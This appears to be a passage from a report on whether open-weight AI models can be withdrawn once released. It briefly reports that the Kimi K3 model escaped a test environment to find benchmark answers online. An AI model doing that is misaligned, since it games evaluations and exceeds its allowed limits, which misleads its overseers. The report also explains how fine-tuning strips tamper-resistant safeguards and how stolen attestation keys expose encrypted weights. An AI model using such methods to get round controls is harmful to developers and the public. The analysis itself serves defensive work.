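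People who look for a withdrawn model elsewhere also risk downloading malware. HiddenLayer found nearly the same password-stealing program in six other repositories named after popular models, including an "uncensored" version of Gemma. This risk would deter some casual users but also endanger researchers with a legitimate reason to study the model.

### Who can run a surviving copy

A person who finds a copy of a very large model still needs a computer that can run it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. Compression, known as quantization, stores each number with fewer bits. At four bits per parameter, the calculation is:

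753 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 376.5 billion bytes, or about 377 gigabytes (GB)

The computer needs some extra memory for the text it is processing. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it faster. But the next token may need different parameters, so the computer has to keep all of the model's parameters available.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights alone | 24 GB graphics cards needed to hold them |
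|---|---|---|
| 16, as published | 1,506 GB | 63 |
| 8 | 753 GB | 32 |
| 4 | 377 GB | 16 |
| 2 | 188 GB | 8 |

An ordinary laptop with 16 or 32 GB of memory cannot hold any of these versions. The median Hugging Face download in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and GLM-5.2 is about 1,850 times as large.

#### Compression and slow machines

Stronger compression makes the model fit on more machines but reduces its quality. Unsloth describes its 4-bit version as "generally lossless". Its 2-bit version, which stores the most important parts with more bits, is about 240 GB, or 84% smaller than the original. It scored about 82% on Unsloth's accuracy test. Many of the errors may be harmless in conversation but could matter more in exploit code, where one wrong number can make the attack fail.

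The 2-bit version fits on a Mac with 256 GB of memory, which costs around $14,000, according to Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth*. A 512 GB machine, which could hold the 4-bit version, costs more than $24,000. Thunder Compute rents out graphics processors, so it has an interest in making ownership look expensive, but these are still large sums for a casual user.

Slow speed is another obstacle. One user on Unsloth's page ran the 4-bit version at about three tokens a second on a workstation with two 96 GB professional graphics cards and 512 GB of ordinary memory. Z.ai's own service produced 103 tokens a second, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. At those speeds, writing a million tokens would take almost four days on the workstation and less than three hours on the service. The user was complaining about the speed, and better settings might have improved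 it. Still, a machine like this is much better suited to answering occasional questions than to running a long automated attack.

#### Rented computers and smaller models

An attacker can rent hardware instead of buying it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on cloud servers, and a criminal could do the same under a false name. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt to break into a simulated company network, using 100 million tokens, would cost only about $46 at Z.ai's prices.

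Renting does make the attacker depend on a company that keeps payment records and can close the account. This helps only if the company finds out what the customer is doing. A service that offers GLM-5.2 by name can stop offering it, but a company that rents out bare servers may not know which model a customer has loaded, and checking would raise privacy concerns for its other customers.

Smaller models lower the hardware barrier further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under the MIT license. At four bits per parameter, its weights need 160 GB, so it would fit on the $14,000 Mac. A smaller model is usually less capable overall, but someone who wants only one dangerous skill could train a small model specifically for it.

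For now, taking GLM-5.2 off the main platforms and hosting services would stop many people who have neither expensive hardware nor the skill to set up a rented server. It would delay a competent criminal group somewhat and would barely affect a government with its own data center.

### When another model does the same job

Removal also achieves little if people can switch to an equally capable model. Events in June 2026 provide a test. On June 13, the day after the US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights three days later.

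The test results are more mixed than the headline of SecureWorld's *Alert*, which claimed that GLM-5.2 had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding". The *Alert* also argued that the restriction had failed to keep similar abilities from adversaries. The first three rows below come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and the last two from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview is the earlier model that Anthropic shared with selected partners in April.

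| Test | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Web development, rated by human voters | 1,593 points | Fable 5: 1,654 |
| Business documents | 1,266 points | Fable 5: 1,587 |
| Fine-tuning other models | 34.3% | Fable 5: 30.7% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | Mythos Preview: 65.6% |

For many programmers, GLM-5.2 was a reasonable substitute for Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 61-point gap means voters would prefer Fable 5's web page about 59% of the time. GLM-5.2 was a much weaker substitute for offensive security work. It also scored well below Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout and reached 38.1% on ExploitBench.

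The claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos seems to overstate narrower results. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which models looked for one type of flaw that lets users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. That is a good result on one task, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could replace Mythos.

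CAISI switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability, but members of the public would have faced those filters. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. Someone who could not get past Fable 5's filters may therefore have found the weaker model more useful. The shutdown took abilities that GLM-5.2 did not replace from anyone who could get past them.

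#### How long the advantage lasts

AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its results do not show how the models would perform against a well-protected company. But they give a rough idea of how much time a shutdown can gain before an open-weight model catches up.

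That time may be shorter for a particular skill. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, with a score of 84.5%, according to Axios. GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 on ExploitBench. Z.ai published the weights on August 28, eleven weeks after the June order. Defenders can use a period like this to repair their systems.

The same reasoning applies to withdrawing an open-weight model. Removing GLM-5.3 in September, when CAISI ranked it above its open-weight rivals in cyber capability, would have led new users to choose a weaker model, at least for a while. Once several developers have published models of similar ability, removing one would mostly change which model people use.

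### Recognizing copies under other names

A platform that wants to remove a model and its derivatives has to recognize them after people rename them. It can find exact copies by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. This check is quick enough to run on every upload. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so the check misses copies that somebody has compressed or trained further.

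To find altered copies, the platform can use a provenance test, which estimates whether one model descends from another. If it has both sets of weights, it can compare them directly. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two independently trained models end up with unrelated weights even if they have the same design. A close match is therefore strong evidence of a shared origin. Altered copies usually still match the original because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and compression rounds them.

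An uploader can disguise the match by rearranging the model's internal units and their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. More careful tests try to undo the rearrangement or use measurements that it doesn't affect.

If a suspect model is available only as a hosted service, an investigator has to compare its answers with those of other models. Suppose the investigator gives the same 1,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect, its supposed parent and several unrelated models. The suspect chooses the same next word as the parent 700 times, while the closest unrelated model matches the parent 520 times. Chance would typically change that gap by only about 20, so a gap of 180 suggests that the suspect is a descendant.

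The result depends on choosing the unrelated models well. A model trained on the parent's answers may agree with it very often without containing any of its weights. Heavy retraining or merging can also make a real descendant look unrelated. A platform that removed models on this evidence alone would make some mistakes, so it should let uploaders explain where their weights came from.

Even a correct match does not show that a derivative is dangerous, because later training may have weakened the ability that caused concern. The platform would have to test the derivative or decide to remove the whole model family. None of these methods can find a copy on a private disk. Hashes can even help people who want a withdrawn model, since anyone who knows the original file's hash can check that a stranger's copy is genuine.

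## Can downloaded weights be made to stop working?

A developer cannot make an ordinary weights file stop working after somebody has downloaded it. It can keep some control over copies on other people's machines if it encrypts the weights and gives the key only to hardware that hides the weights from the machine's owner. Google already does this for some customers of its Gemini models. Another approach is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability or is hard to retrain, which reduces the need to withdraw it. The developer has to take either approach before release, because it cannot change copies that people already hold.

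### Why an expiry date fails

Many commercial programs stop working on a set date or check online that the customer has paid. Defeating such a check takes some skill because it is embedded deep in a finished program. A weights file, by contrast, is data that a separate program loads, and several popular loading programs are open source, so users can change them. If the developer put an expiry date in the file, the user's program could ignore it. If the developer supplied its own program with a license check, the user could remove the check or load the weights with another program.

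A developer could instead train the model to refuse every request after a certain date. But a model has no clock, so somebody has to include the date in its input. The user could supply an old date, or could probably remove the refusal with fine-tuning that takes little compute.

Encryption alone doesn't solve the problem either. A computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and on an ordinary machine the owner can then copy them from memory. Cryptographers can calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges these methods too immature for large AI models. The developer therefore needs a computer whose owner cannot see everything it is doing.

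### Releasing the key only to protected hardware

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell chips that can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read. The environment also lets others verify what it is running. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, published design principles for running AI models inside such environments. One use they describe is installing a model on a customer's premises without sharing the weights with the customer.

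In outline, the design works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights. The encrypted file can sit on any disk, since nobody can use it without the key.
2. The customer's machine starts a small loading program inside the protected area. The hardware computes hashes of the program and the software beneath it, and signs them with a secret key of its own. This signed statement is called an attestation.
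3. The loading program sends the attestation to the developer's key server, along with a newly made public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the loading program can decrypt it.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program that the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights and sends it back.
5. The loading program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and begins to answer requests.

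If a customer altered the loading program to save a copy of the weights, the program's hash would change and the server would refuse to send the key. The customer also needs assurance about the program, because it handles the customer's private data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to read the program's source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. A customer could then see any shutdown rule before signing a contract. Customers may also want someone besides the cloud company to check attestations. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) announced that one of Google's protected cloud services could use an Intel service to check the attestation independently before any key is released.

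#### Renewal and refusal

These five steps control only whether a copy can start. If the developer later refuses to send the key, the model cannot restart, but a copy already running has the key and can continue. To be able to stop a running copy, the developer must approve only loading programs that periodically request new permission and erase the key and the weights if none arrives. The program also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back.

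If each permission lasts 24 hours and the program requests a new one every six hours, the copy will run for another 18 to 24 hours after the developer starts refusing. It will also keep running through an internet outage of up to 18 hours. A shorter permission would make withdrawal faster, but more ordinary outages would then stop the model for customers who had done nothing wrong.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when a copy of the model needs to decrypt the weights. They propose this to prevent theft, but it would also let someone decide each time whether another copy should start.

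The best place to keep the key depends on which danger worries the developer more. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own key server, but this is harder to build securely. A third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it leave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the two highest security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* effectively require this. Keeping the key there protects best against theft but complicates withdrawal, because the developer has no key to withhold and must rely on the shutdown rule in the loading program. A third party could also hold the key, which raises separate questions about trust.

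### Gemini on customers' own machines

Google has sold a system of this kind since 2025. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) announced that customers could run Gemini in their own buildings on Google Distributed Cloud, with or without an outside connection. Early customers included the Japanese telecom company KDDI and government technology agencies in Singapore, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the protection covers graphics processors as well as the main processors. The graphics processors need protection because they do most of a model's calculations and use the decrypted weights.

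Google Cloud's *how it works* describes the connected version, in which the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, in an exact configuration that Google has certified, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs in protected virtual machines that exchange a regular signal, or "heartbeat", with Google. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the signal returns.

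Google could probably use these protections to recall a model, although Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents their purpose as keeping model weights and customers' prompts private. If Google stopped answering one customer's heartbeat, that customer's copy should shut down about half an hour later, even though the customer owns the machine and has the encrypted weights on site. With this setup, the license clauses that reserve a right to restrict a model remotely would have some practical force.

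However, many customers who want Gemini on their own premises also want it disconnected from Google. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports new features for organizations that keep sensitive data in disconnected systems, including defense and intelligence users. Since April 2026, the cloud company Cirrascale has offered Gemini on a server that can run with no connection to the internet or to Google. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, explained that the weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off, and that the machine shuts down and records the violation if somebody tampers with the protected area. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer briefly makes a private connection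 or exchanges the whole server.

Tampering therefore stops this machine, but if Google learned that the model was dangerous, it could not stop the machine by withholding a signal, because the server receives none while it is disconnected.

Google also plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners run for customers in Europe and elsewhere who want independence from foreign control. The partner can run the system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block updates, according to 葉 (2026) in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*. Google had not given a launch date by mid-November.

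| Version | Connection to Google | How Google could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Connected server | Constant | Stop the heartbeat; the model shuts down after about 30 minutes |
| Disconnected Cirrascale server | None, except perhaps to load a new version | Persuade the customer to unplug it, or collect the machine |
| Google Cloud Dedicated (planned) | Can run for 12 months without one | Persuade the local operator, or wait |

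Customers are paying for this independence, and it lengthens the time a withdrawal would take. After the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 in June, a European ministry would have good reason to prefer the 12-month version. A developer could offer a compromise, such as a 30-day permission, but Google's products suggest that some buyers want more.

A model behind this kind of lock is also not open-weight in the usual sense. Only organizations that can afford the right server can run it, and they cannot examine the weights or freely retrain them. Some outside research is still possible. In August 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a sealed setup that hid the weights from the testers and the test questions from Google (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*). But a hobbyist or a small university lab would lose most of what makes open weights useful.

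### How the lock can fail

The customer has the machine and can work on it in private for months. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail that uses this kind of access. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they observed the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations. They showed that the attack could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which relies partly on the main processor.

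An attacker with a signing key can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one. The developer's server would then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could copy the decrypted weights, and the model could spread like any other leaked file. Intel and AMD say their protections are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a cloud data center with guards and locked doors, but it is a serious gap when the developer wants to keep the weights from the machine's owner.

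Attackers can exploit other weaknesses without opening the machine. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI company's own protected service, lists leaks through the timing of operations as a remaining risk and an active area of research. A mistake in the loading program could also expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a poorly protected backup elsewhere can defeat the whole arrangement.

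The lock is therefore most reliable with customers who are unlikely to attack it. A bank that breaks into its own Gemini server risks its contract and its reputation, while an anonymous criminal buyer risks much less. The bank would probably also obey a letter from Google asking it to stop. But the lock protects against a dishonest employee or a hacker at the bank, and it lets Google act at once without waiting for the bank to respond.

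### Licensed chips and "loyal" models

Some researchers would put the control in the chip rather than in the delivery of one model. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, examines AI chips that need a renewable license, with export controls in mind. Under its "offline licensing" proposal, each chip would allow a limited amount of use, then stop or slow down until its owner loaded a new license. The chip could check the license's digital signature without an internet connection. A government could then refuse to renew the licenses of a buyer who had smuggled the chips or resold them to a banned customer.

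Licensing chips would be a blunt way to withdraw a model, because the license covers the chip and everything that runs on it. If a regulator refused to renew a data center's licenses because it was running GLM-5.3, the data center's weather forecasts and medical research would stop too. The regulator could instead renew the licenses only if the owner deleted the model, but it would have to check that the owner had done so. In theory, chips could be designed to run only approved models. That would give whoever approves the models enormous power over how AI is used, and the chips would have to detect altered copies, which even platforms with full access to the files find difficult.

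Licensed AI chips of this kind are still a proposal. Current chips have some of the necessary parts, such as a check that their built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. But chips people already own would keep working without a license, and a small model needs only a few of them.

*OML* (Cheng et al., 2024) proposes a model format that would be "open, monetizable, and loyal". Anyone could download such a model, but it would work properly only when the user's request came with the owner's permission. The owner could charge for each use and could withdraw the model by giving no more permissions. The methods considered include protected hardware, which has the weaknesses described above; advanced cryptography, which is too slow for large models; and software that is deliberately hard to understand, which a skilled user may eventually bypass.

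The project's first version is more modest. It uses fingerprints, which are secret questions that the owner has trained the model to answer in unusual ways. If a company offers the model without permission, the owner can ask a secret question, recognize the answer and demand payment. Fingerprints do not stop the model from running, and they do not help against someone who runs a copy in private.

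### Models that resist retraining

A developer that cannot recall a model may still be able to make it less useful to an attacker. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues tried to build a model that would keep its ordinary abilities but learn a forbidden task poorly when somebody fine-tuned it. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker teaching the model the forbidden task, and adjusted the weights to make that teaching less effective.

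"Self-Destructing Models" tested the method on a small language model that read short biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the forbidden one was to identify the person's gender. The method largely prevented the model from learning the forbidden task and did not harm its performance on the permitted one. Despite the paper's title, the weights stay the same until somebody tries to retrain them, and retraining them for the forbidden task gives poor results.

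In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to larger language models. Their training also simulated attacks, and they reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples.

In later tests, other researchers often got past the safeguards by changing details of the attacks, such as the training settings. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, conclude from a series of such studies that people can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred training steps or fewer. They left Tamirisa's method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

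Downloaded weights are hard to defend mainly because the developer has to choose its defense before release. An attacker can then study the weights and try one method after another, while the developer cannot respond. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic goal is to make removing them so laborious that fewer people succeed.

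### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Preventing a model from learning something may be more effective than suppressing it afterward. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the text for one model and removed documents on risky areas of biology for others.

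Checking hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing, so the researchers used a two-stage filter. The first stage searched for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers and other documents on risky subjects. More than 90% of the documents passed because they contained fewer than two of the terms. A second, small AI model then estimated whether each remaining document was really about a risky subject or just about ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

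The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. It discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training, including a lot of harmless science, but they found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge safely by asking multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after training can withstand.

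This is the strongest published result of its kind, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A small model can process that much text in less than a day on one good AI chip. An attacker with more text could continue for longer, although collecting good material on a specialized and secretive subject may be harder than paying for the computing.

The filtered models had a second weakness. They lacked the dangerous knowledge but could use it when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. A method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, helped with this. But none of the defenses in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing information. Filtering is therefore more useful against people who don't know where to find the information than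 against experts who already have it.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science has given fairly durable results, while filtering out narrow topics or bad habits such as toxic language has not. They also cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in which filtering did not work. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

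### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to separate those two abilities in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

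| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts met Moonshot's own standard because they lowered the new model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. But the released model was still far better at this than Kimi K3. The rest of the new training had raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those, about a sixth. A model that succeeds at four out of five tasks is still very useful to an attacker, who could choose DeepSeek's model instead.

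The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* suggests why the effect was small. Few ordinary tasks require detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, so the biology filter could remove it with little harm to the model's other abilities. Finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Deeper cuts might have lowered the hacking score further, but they could also have made the model worse at the coding work its customers wanted. The scores also do not measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the published weights.

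Z.ai faced a similar choice with GLM-5.3, although filtering text might not have helped much, because a large part of that model's cyber ability came from practice at finding flaws. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could have left out that part of the training, or kept the resulting model on its own servers and published a weaker one.

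## Can staged release or escrow keep withdrawal possible?

A developer can fully withdraw a model only while nobody outside its control has the weights. Staged release prolongs that period by widening access in steps, so the developer can stop at each one. In escrow, a third party holds the weights, or the key to them, and releases them only on agreed conditions. Both arrangements can stop the next release, but neither can retrieve copies people already have. Their value therefore depends on someone discovering a hazard before the next release and the developer then withholding the model.

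### GPT-2, published in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It held back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5.

OpenAI's staff used the time to watch online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. They found people discussing misuse, most of whom seemed to know little about machine learning, but no evidence that anyone was attempting it. Researchers at four outside institutions also studied the model. A Cornell survey found that readers thought the full model's text was only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune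 GPT-2 to write propaganda. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far and published the full model.

This was a sensible way to learn about a new kind of model, but it gave OpenAI no way to recall a model it had released. If its partners had discovered a serious hazard in September, OpenAI could have withheld the largest version, but the three smaller ones would have stayed in circulation. Watching forums was also a weak test, since a government propaganda office would be unlikely to discuss its plans there. OpenAI also did not control the timetable alone. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size and similar quality. They estimated that it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train.

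### LLaMA and the limits of a gate

Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023 with its first LLaMA models, of up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply and agree to noncommercial terms before they could download the weights. About a week later, somebody leaked the weights by posting a link on the message board 4chan, and Meta's takedown notices could not contain the leak.

Every approved applicant had a complete, working copy, so a single careless or disloyal recipient could leak it. If each recipient independently has a 1-in-200 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.995²⁰) and about 92% with 500. Meta later said that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, and a company that gives copies to even a small share of that many researchers will probably have a leak.

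A developer can mark each recipient's copy slightly differently to make leaks traceable. This may deter a university laboratory, which has a reputation to protect, but it does not retrieve a leaked file. Gated downloads are therefore best suited to a few recipients with good security, and a developer should plan as if a wider gated release will become public.

### Trusted partners first

Developers in 2026 have mostly kept the weights on their own servers during the early stages of release. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 for around 20 partner organizations that the US government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Two White House offices had asked for the restriction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its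 launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that agreeing was the best way to reach a wide release quickly, The Information reported.

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and still let legitimate users work efficiently. It had already run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Human testing continued during the preview. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared the general launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. The models went on general release on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

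In a preview like this, twenty trusted organizations can report that a filter blocks their ordinary work, and skilled ones may discover abilities the developer missed. They are unlikely to behave like criminals, so their use reveals little about how criminals would use the model. But OpenAI still held the weights after July 9, so it lost no control when it widened access. Anthropic had followed the same pattern in April with its first Mythos model.

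Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on October 23 that the model was available in its apps and API, and that the full weights would follow by November 4. The weights appeared on schedule, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Huawei had announced software support for running the model on Huawei chips. During the 12 days before the release, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model from everyone by closing its service. But because it had announced the deadline on the first day, customers and chip companies expected the weights regardless of what the hosted period revealed. Moonshot could still have withheld them, but it would have had to explain why in public.

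It had some reason to be cautious. The previous model, Kimi K3, came out in July and drew scrutiny the next month because it had escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts.

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 in August was a more deliberate safety measure. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

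| Model | First stage | Next stage | Time between them | Could the developer still switch it off afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Weights of the smallest version | Larger versions, then the full model | Almost nine months in total | No |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights for approved researchers | Public, through a leak | About a week | No |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hosted, for around 20 organizations | Hosted, for everyone | 13 days | Yes |
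| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hosted, with security partners first | Public weights | 14 days | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Hosted, for everyone | Public weights | 12 days | No |

### What a waiting period buys

A simple model shows how much a wait of this length can achieve. Suppose a released model has a hazard that takes 60 days on average to find, and that testers are equally likely to find it on any day until they succeed. The chance that they find it within T days is then

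1 − exp(−T/60)

For Moonshot's 12 days this gives 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. A wait of 90 days would give about 78%.

Suppose a developer initially believes there is a 30% chance of a serious hidden hazard. Under the same assumptions, the last column of the table gives the chance that remains if testers find nothing during the wait.

| Days of waiting | Chance of finding the hazard, if there is one | Chance that a hazard remains, if nobody has found one |
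|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 12 | 18% | 26% |
| 14 | 21% | 25% |
| 30 | 39% | 21% |
| 90 | 78% | 9% |
| 180 | 95% | 2% |

The developer therefore learns very little from twelve quiet days, since the chance of a hidden hazard falls only from 30% to 26%. After 90 quiet days, it would be below 10%.

The 60-day average is only an illustration, because nobody has good data on how long such discoveries take. GLM-5.3's history suggests that 60 days is not absurdly long. Epoch AI's study of attacks on Firefox appeared 77 days after Z.ai announced the model and 63 days after it released the weights. The two-week wait between the announcement and the release was unlikely to be long enough for the study to appear first.

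The daily chance of discovery also depends on who is looking. If a developer doubled the number of good testers and this halved the average time to discovery to 30 days, a 12-day wait would find the hazard 33% of the time. Paying for more testers may well be cheaper than delaying a product. But the daily chance probably isn't constant. Testers tend to find the easy problems first, so later weeks may produce fewer discoveries than the formula predicts, and the remaining hazards may be ones that only a patient attacker would notice. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes this as a central problem for anyone deciding whether to publish weights.

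Even if a wait reveals nothing new about the model, it can give defenders with early access time to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But somebody has to write a fix for each flaw and users have to install it, and two weeks is not long for volunteers who maintain a project in their spare time.

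### Hazards that hosted testing can miss

The formula works only if testers can find the hazard. Outside testers of a hosted model usually just send requests and read the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that such tests do not let auditors assess the risks of modifying a model. It describes audits with full access to the weights as one of the two most important tools for managing open-weight models, along with careful selection of the training data.

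A hosted test can therefore make a model look safe when it is dangerous to publish. The host's filters and the model's refusals may hide an ability that anyone with the weights could unlock. Someone may also train the model to do something it could not do when tested.

Evo, a model trained on DNA, is an example of this last problem. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Less than a month after they published the weights, somebody had fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of viruses that infect humans, according to a comment quoted in NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open weights. Those particular viruses are useful in gene therapy and are not known to cause disease, but the case shows how quickly an outsider can supply data that a developer has left out.

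Keeping a model hosted for longer will not reveal any hazards that appear only after people change the weights. If 40% of hazards were of this kind, a 90-day hosted period would find a hazard 47% of the time (0.6 × 78%), and even an endless one would find it at most 60% of the time.

The developer has the weights, so it can close part of this gap itself. OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety tests. It fine-tuned them for malicious tasks and concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than models already available. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar check by Thinking Machines, an American AI company, on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it published in 2026. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they did no better on dangerous tasks than existing open models. Four outside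 organizations also tested the models before release.

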